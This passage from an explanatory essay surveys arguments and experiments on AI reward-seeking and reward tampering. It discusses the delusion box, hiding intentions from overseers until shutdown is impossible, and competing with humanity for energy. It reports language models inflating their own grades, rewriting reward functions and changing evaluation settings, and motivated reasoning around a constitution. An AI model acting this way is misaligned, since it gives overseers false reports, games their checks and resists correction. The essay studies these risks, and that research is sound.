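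Experience may not correct the error, because the program's forecasts of the weight are accurate. Any Bayesian learner is guaranteed to predict almost as well as the best of its hypotheses. If that hypothesis had a prior probability of 1/1,024, the learner's total extra loss is at most 10 bits, however long it runs. But this guarantee covers only what the agent observes, not hidden facts such as the number of rolls. If none of the hypotheses is true, the agent's beliefs about those facts can stay wrong forever.

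An agent could allow for this by assigning some probability to being fooled by something it can't represent. That would make it more cautious about successes that seem too easy. But the agent couldn't use such a vague possibility to work out which successes to distrust, and if it gave the possibility too much weight, it would hardly act at all.

Evidence from outside the situation is more useful. A camera in the cupboard would show ten rolls, and a person who opened the door would see them. A better model also helps, and a more capable agent will usually have one. But that agent will also be able to reach places and build things unlike anything in its experience. Its model is least reliable in those cases, and its designers may have no other way to check what has happened.

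## Do trained AI systems show these incentives?

The agents described so far want a high score because their inventors defined them that way. Engineers instead train most of today's AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a person or a program gives it a numerical reward, and a training program adjusts the system so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Nobody writes a utility function into the trained system, so researchers disagree about whether it would want reward at all, and the answer affects how to interpret the experiments.

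### Taking the fish

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares a trained AI system to a bear. A cub learns tricks because its trainer gives it fish. Once it is a full-grown grizzly, it realises that it can take the fish from the trainer's hands, and it no longer has a reason to do tricks.

An AI system's reward is a number in a computer's memory. During training, people watch the system closely and it never touches that number. Later it may learn how reinforcement learning works and notice that each of its past successes put a high value in a particular memory location. Writing to that location would then be enough to score perfectly on every task. As with the delusion box, this would also yield more reward than doing the tasks as intended, because the system can have the maximum reward at every step, even when nobody has asked it for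 anything.

Bengio and colleagues argue that this is the only rational course for an agent that takes maximising reward seriously. People would probably switch the system off if they noticed, so it would have reason to hide its intentions until they could no longer stop it. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker had a similar reason to guard its code after it found the delusion box.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, start from how an agent learns its goal. A reward is a message that something in the world is satisfactory, but the agent has to work out what. It may conclude that the satisfactory thing was the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

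*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article by Cohen and Hutter in The Conversation, illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. The agent sees the number through a camera. Its past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number in the camera's view, so it can't tell which one its reward depends on. To find out, it can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, and from that point it tries to control what the camera sees.

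An agent that plans far ahead gives up little reward by running this test. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent has 1,000 steps left. Using one step for the test loses at most 0.6. If the reward is the number the camera sees, a paper marked "1" gains 0.4 at each of the other 999 steps, or about 400 in all. The test is therefore worth running if the agent thinks the probability of this is above about 0.15 per cent. Ring and Orseau assumed that their agent had explored enough to be confident about the box. Cohen and Hutter give a reason for it to explore, provided the test doesn't look dangerous.

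The agent would then want to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. More energy would always help it do this, so it would compete with humanity for all the energy on Earth.

The conclusion assumes, among other things, that the agent has no strong built-in conviction that the box is what counts, and that it could beat people in a contest for power. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* lists six assumptions. The first is that an advanced agent will form hypotheses about how its environment works at least as well as a human would. Cohen includes hypotheses about where the agent's reward comes from, and his critics doubt that a trained system would pursue whatever it identified as the source.

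### What a reward does in training

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reinforcement learning needn't produce a system that wants reward. He calls such a system a reward optimizer and defines it by its choices. It reliably prefers getting the reward without eating pizza to eating pizza without getting the reward.

His reasoning is easiest to follow in a simple training method called REINFORCE, which adjusts a network's settings after each action:

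change in settings = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × direction that makes the action more likely

The baseline is a running average of recent rewards. If a delivery earns 0.9 when the baseline is 0.6, the training program makes that delivery's actions more likely. If it earns 0.3, the program makes them less likely. The reward affects only the size and sign of the adjustment, so the network needn't contain any representation of the reward. The program makes no adjustment for an action the system never tries, however much reward it would have earned, so if the system never opened a delusion box during training, the box's huge reward had no effect on the network.

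Bengio and colleagues assume that a trained system keeps trying to maximise the rewards it expects. But a system that wants to deliver parcels, one that wants to please its trainer and one that wants reward could behave identically in training. The method above doesn't determine which one emerges.

Turner's argument is narrower than his essay's title suggests. He added a note in 2023 saying that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a system's behaviour without using a learned model to plan. It therefore doesn't cover the kind of agent that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne analyse, which predicts its future rewards and plans to raise them.

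Cohen accepts that a chess program could earn a lot of reward while trying only to win at chess, but replies that some tasks require a system to pursue reward deliberately. Suppose a system keeps encountering unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to use the early rounds to find out what brings reward. A system that has learned this strategy should at least consider it in other settings, where it would also work.

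One critic answers with the example of a monk who correctly predicts that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but refuses them for much the same reason that Hibbard avoids methamphetamine. Cohen replies that a system's deeper motives don't matter if it is trying to maximise reward. That is fair for the video games, where everybody expects the system to try to maximise its score. But it doesn't show that the system would also try to maximise reward when delivering parcels, which Cohen's argument requires.

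### What feedback can't penalise

Demski agrees with Turner that training a system with reward doesn't by definition make it seek reward, but he worries that training can't select against a system that does. Suppose a trainer rewards deliveries after looking at a photograph of the doorstep, and he misjudges 3 cases out of 100. A system that tracks real deliveries will predict 97 of his rewards correctly, while one that tracks what he will conclude from the photograph will predict all 100. Demski argues that, in general, an accurate model of the process that gives the rewards predicts them at least as well as any rival of similar competence. Better feedback could eliminate the trainer's errors, but the two systems would then only tie.

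Turner replies that the timing of rewards may matter more than their content. If a system comes to care about making diamonds before it knows anything about its training, it may already be earning high rewards when it learns how they arise. Later adjustments could then be too small to give it a new goal. He also argues that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever inside the system made the rewarded actions more likely, rather than selecting the hypothesis that best predicts reward. A goal of making diamonds can make those actions more likely without predicting any rewards.

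Demski doubts, with low confidence, that the order of training data matters so much. He thinks deep networks may behave roughly as if every hypothesis were present from the start, so that a piece of data has about the same effect whenever it arrives. This may be truer of language models than of systems that learn mainly by reinforcement. Turner objects that this argument would also rule out cases where order clearly matters. For example, if a system that cares about diamonds learned about its training and immediately set its own learning rate to zero, no later feedback could change it.

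The two positions are largely compatible. Demski's point is about what feedback can rule out, and Turner's is about what training is likely to produce. Reward-seeking could be consistent with the feedback in every training run even if most runs produced something else.

Turner's diamond-maker is also less reassuring than his argument requires, because it interferes with its own training. Quintin Pope says an AI system would probably want to control its reward button so that nobody could change its values against its wishes. The rock-collecting agent that walked around its user had the same motive. A system could therefore tamper with its reward without wanting reward, so a record of tampering wouldn't show who was right.

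Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, when he argued that a system would form its values before it learned what reward was. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reward-seeking from the start. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce reward-seeking spontaneously.

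### Models that mark their own work

Africa and Ting tested a very simple opportunity for wireheading. They let language models grade their own answers and used the grades as rewards.

They first proved that inflating the grade is the best policy under three conditions. Inflation always earns the maximum reward of 1, honest work earns at most some lower amount r, and the chance to inflate never goes away. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, inflating forever is worth

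1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

One honest step followed by the best possible future is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is at least 1 − r less than the value of self-delusion from the start. If an honest step earns a reward of 0.7, the agent loses at least 0.3 by taking it, whatever the discount factor. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent had to be fairly sure that a delusion box existed, but this agent has no such uncertainty. However, the proof concerns the optimal policy, which training may not find.

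In the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two fairly small language models, each worked on three tasks. They classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. An external measure scored every answer. For summaries, this was ROUGE, which compares a summary's wording with that of a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples, and used REINFORCE. There were three conditions:

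| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The external score |
| Honest | Yes | The external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The important comparison is between the last two rows. The model receives the same request for a grade in both, so any extra inflation under Selfgrade must come from rewarding the grade. Despite its name, the Honest condition ignores the grade rather than rewarding honest grading.

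The effect was largest for summaries. Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. Under Control, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest, so rewarding the grade added about 0.37.

The remaining 0.55 is overconfidence that the models showed when they gained nothing from inflation. Part of it may be due to ROUGE, which can give a good summary a low score for using different words from the reference.

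On the film reviews, inflation under Selfgrade was only about 0.20. Under Honest, inflation was close to zero or negative on both the reviews and the arithmetic, where a model can more easily tell whether it is right. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make honest reward less certain, so a guaranteed high grade becomes attractive earlier in training.

Llama mostly abandoned the tasks under Selfgrade, but Mistral still got 75 per cent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting think that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. That is hard to reconcile with their design, because a correct answer earned nothing in this condition. Mistral may simply have kept a skill it already had. Under the REINFORCE formula, training doesn't consistently push answers towards being right or wrong when the reward doesn't depend on them.

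These results show that the models learned to make false reports. The experimenters had made the report itself the reward, so the models did this without breaking into a grader. The results don't show that the models wanted reward, because REINFORCE made high grades more likely each time a model happened to give one, and would do so even if the model had no concept of reward.

The experiment also can't show whether the models believed their grades. A model that grades a poor summary 0.95 might still recognise a better one. Experimenters could check by showing it pairs of summaries and asking which was better, without rewarding its answer. If it chose as well as before training, only its reports would have changed.

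Africa and Ting acknowledge that two small models and three tasks are limited evidence, and that inflating a grade is a structurally simple kind of manipulation. Larger models might not do it, or might do it more subtly. They also warn that separating the grade from the reward may not be enough, because a model that understands its situation could inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, even if the grades never affected its training.

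### Interfering with the grader

A trained system can also mislead its grader by manipulating what the grader sees. Africa and Ting cite a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. This was in effect a false report, made with an image instead of a number. The gripper did not alter the grading process, and nothing suggests that it was mistaken about where the object was.

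Bengio and colleagues are more concerned about systems that change the grading process itself. They cite an experiment by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), who trained a language model on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious ways of gaming a score. The researchers then gave the model a chance to rewrite its own reward function, and it did in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials.

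Bengio and colleagues treat this as evidence that advanced systems are already capable of weak forms of reward tampering, at least in scenarios built to test for it. Turner thinks the low rate supports his view that trained systems don't care about the reward signal. The experiment supports both claims, since the first is about what the model can do and the second is about what it tends to do. A low rate is still a problem for a system that performs millions of tasks, because tampering successfully in even one task in 10,000 would mean a hundred cases per million.

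In July 2026, by OpenAI's own account, some of its agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

Actions like these interfere with a grader, but they don't require the system to have false beliefs. A system that rewrites its reward function may still correctly believe that it hasn't done the task.

The motive is harder to establish. When a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", Turner points out, it might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about how AI systems think. It might also want the reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. He would be persuaded by a system that reliably chose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He suggests a rate above 70 per cent across varied tasks, in a system trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and never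 told to seek reward. The system would also have to act on the reward signal itself, so finding an unintended solution, such as writing a test's expected answers into a program, wouldn't count.

### Reasoning towards the rewarded answer

Experiments on motivated reasoning are more relevant to self-delusion than cases of false grades or tampering, which need not change what a system believes. People engage in motivated reasoning when they start from a conclusion they want, stress the points in its favour and play down the rest. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) looked for the same pattern in a language model whose instructions conflicted with its training.

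They trained five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, each for a different setting. One version learned to comply with harmful requests. Each of the other four learned to recommend one kind of option: safe, risky, immediate payoff or delayed payoff. For each training question, the model wrote 16 responses, each with its reasoning followed by an answer. Training made responses like the highest-scoring one more likely and responses like the lowest-scoring one less likely. It went through the questions ten times.

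At test time, Howe and Carroll added a "constitution", a list of principles that called for the opposite behaviour. For instance, a model trained to recommend immediate payoffs had to follow principles that favoured long-term benefit.

As training went on, the models obeyed these principles less and produced more strained arguments that they were following them. In one case, the constitution required the option with the greatest long-term benefit. The model chose the immediate payoff, misread a principle about helpfulness as supporting its choice, and dismissed the larger payoff, which came a year later, as something it might not need by then. In another, the model concluded that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would lead to change.

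Howe and Carroll used a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to rate the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). To check the model's ratings, one of them rated 50 examples from a single setting. The two ratings were identical in 27 cases and within one point in 46, though in one case they were at opposite ends of the scale.

This pattern can appear without harmful requests. A model trained to make safe choices and another trained to make risky ones each found reasons to disregard a constitution that prescribed the opposite. Williams and colleagues had already noticed similar reasoning in models they trained on users' ratings, and called it "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). Those models almost always justified harmful actions by appealing to the user's well-being, even in situations the researchers had designed to make this as hard as possible. Sometimes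 they did so by misreading the situation.

Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, and whether any of this is a change in belief depends on that distinction. Reasoning is motivated if the thinking itself leans towards a conclusion fixed in advance. Written reasoning is unfaithful if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. A model could sincerely follow a biased argument and write it down accurately, or write a careful, balanced argument that had no part in its choice.

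Howe and Carroll measured how motivated the models' written reasoning looked in these experiments, but not whether it was faithful, so their results could reflect either changed beliefs or false reports. If the reasoning was faithful, the models had come to misunderstand what their instructions asked for, which would be a change in belief, but if it was unfaithful, they may have understood the instructions and offered an excuse, which would be a false report.

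Even a real change in belief would differ from Plan B in the archive example, where the agent edits its model of the designers because it foresees that the edited model will approve of what it does. Howe and Carroll's models had no such incentive, because the constitution was absent during training and misreading it couldn't have increased their reward. Training rewarded certain answers, and the convenient interpretations appeared later, when the principles conflicted with those answers. A system may therefore develop a self-serving account of what people want from it even if it never gained anything by holding one.

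Part of the effect may come from how Howe and Carroll asked their questions. In every setting except the one with harmful requests, the prompt asked the model what it thought the right answer was before going through the principles. That order makes it easy to commit to an answer and defend it afterwards. When Howe and Carroll simply told the models to follow the constitution, obedience was higher, but in most settings it still declined with training. They ran each experiment once, on a single family of models, with training data that conflicted entirely with the later instructions. A company's training data would normally contain far fewer such conflicts, and nobody knows whether the effect would shrink in proportion. The questions were also easy enough to answer without written reasoning, so the models could reason badly without hurting their answers.

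A further test could help show whether a trained model misunderstands its constitution or is making excuses for its own answer. Experimenters could show the model another system's answer and ask whether it complies with the same constitution. If the model judged others correctly while excusing itself, it would still understand the principles. If it misread them in both cases, the misunderstanding would be more than an excuse for its own answer. The experimenters would have to hide the other system's reasoning, because a copy of Llama without the extra training correctly rejected some answers on their own but approved them when it saw the reasoning behind them.
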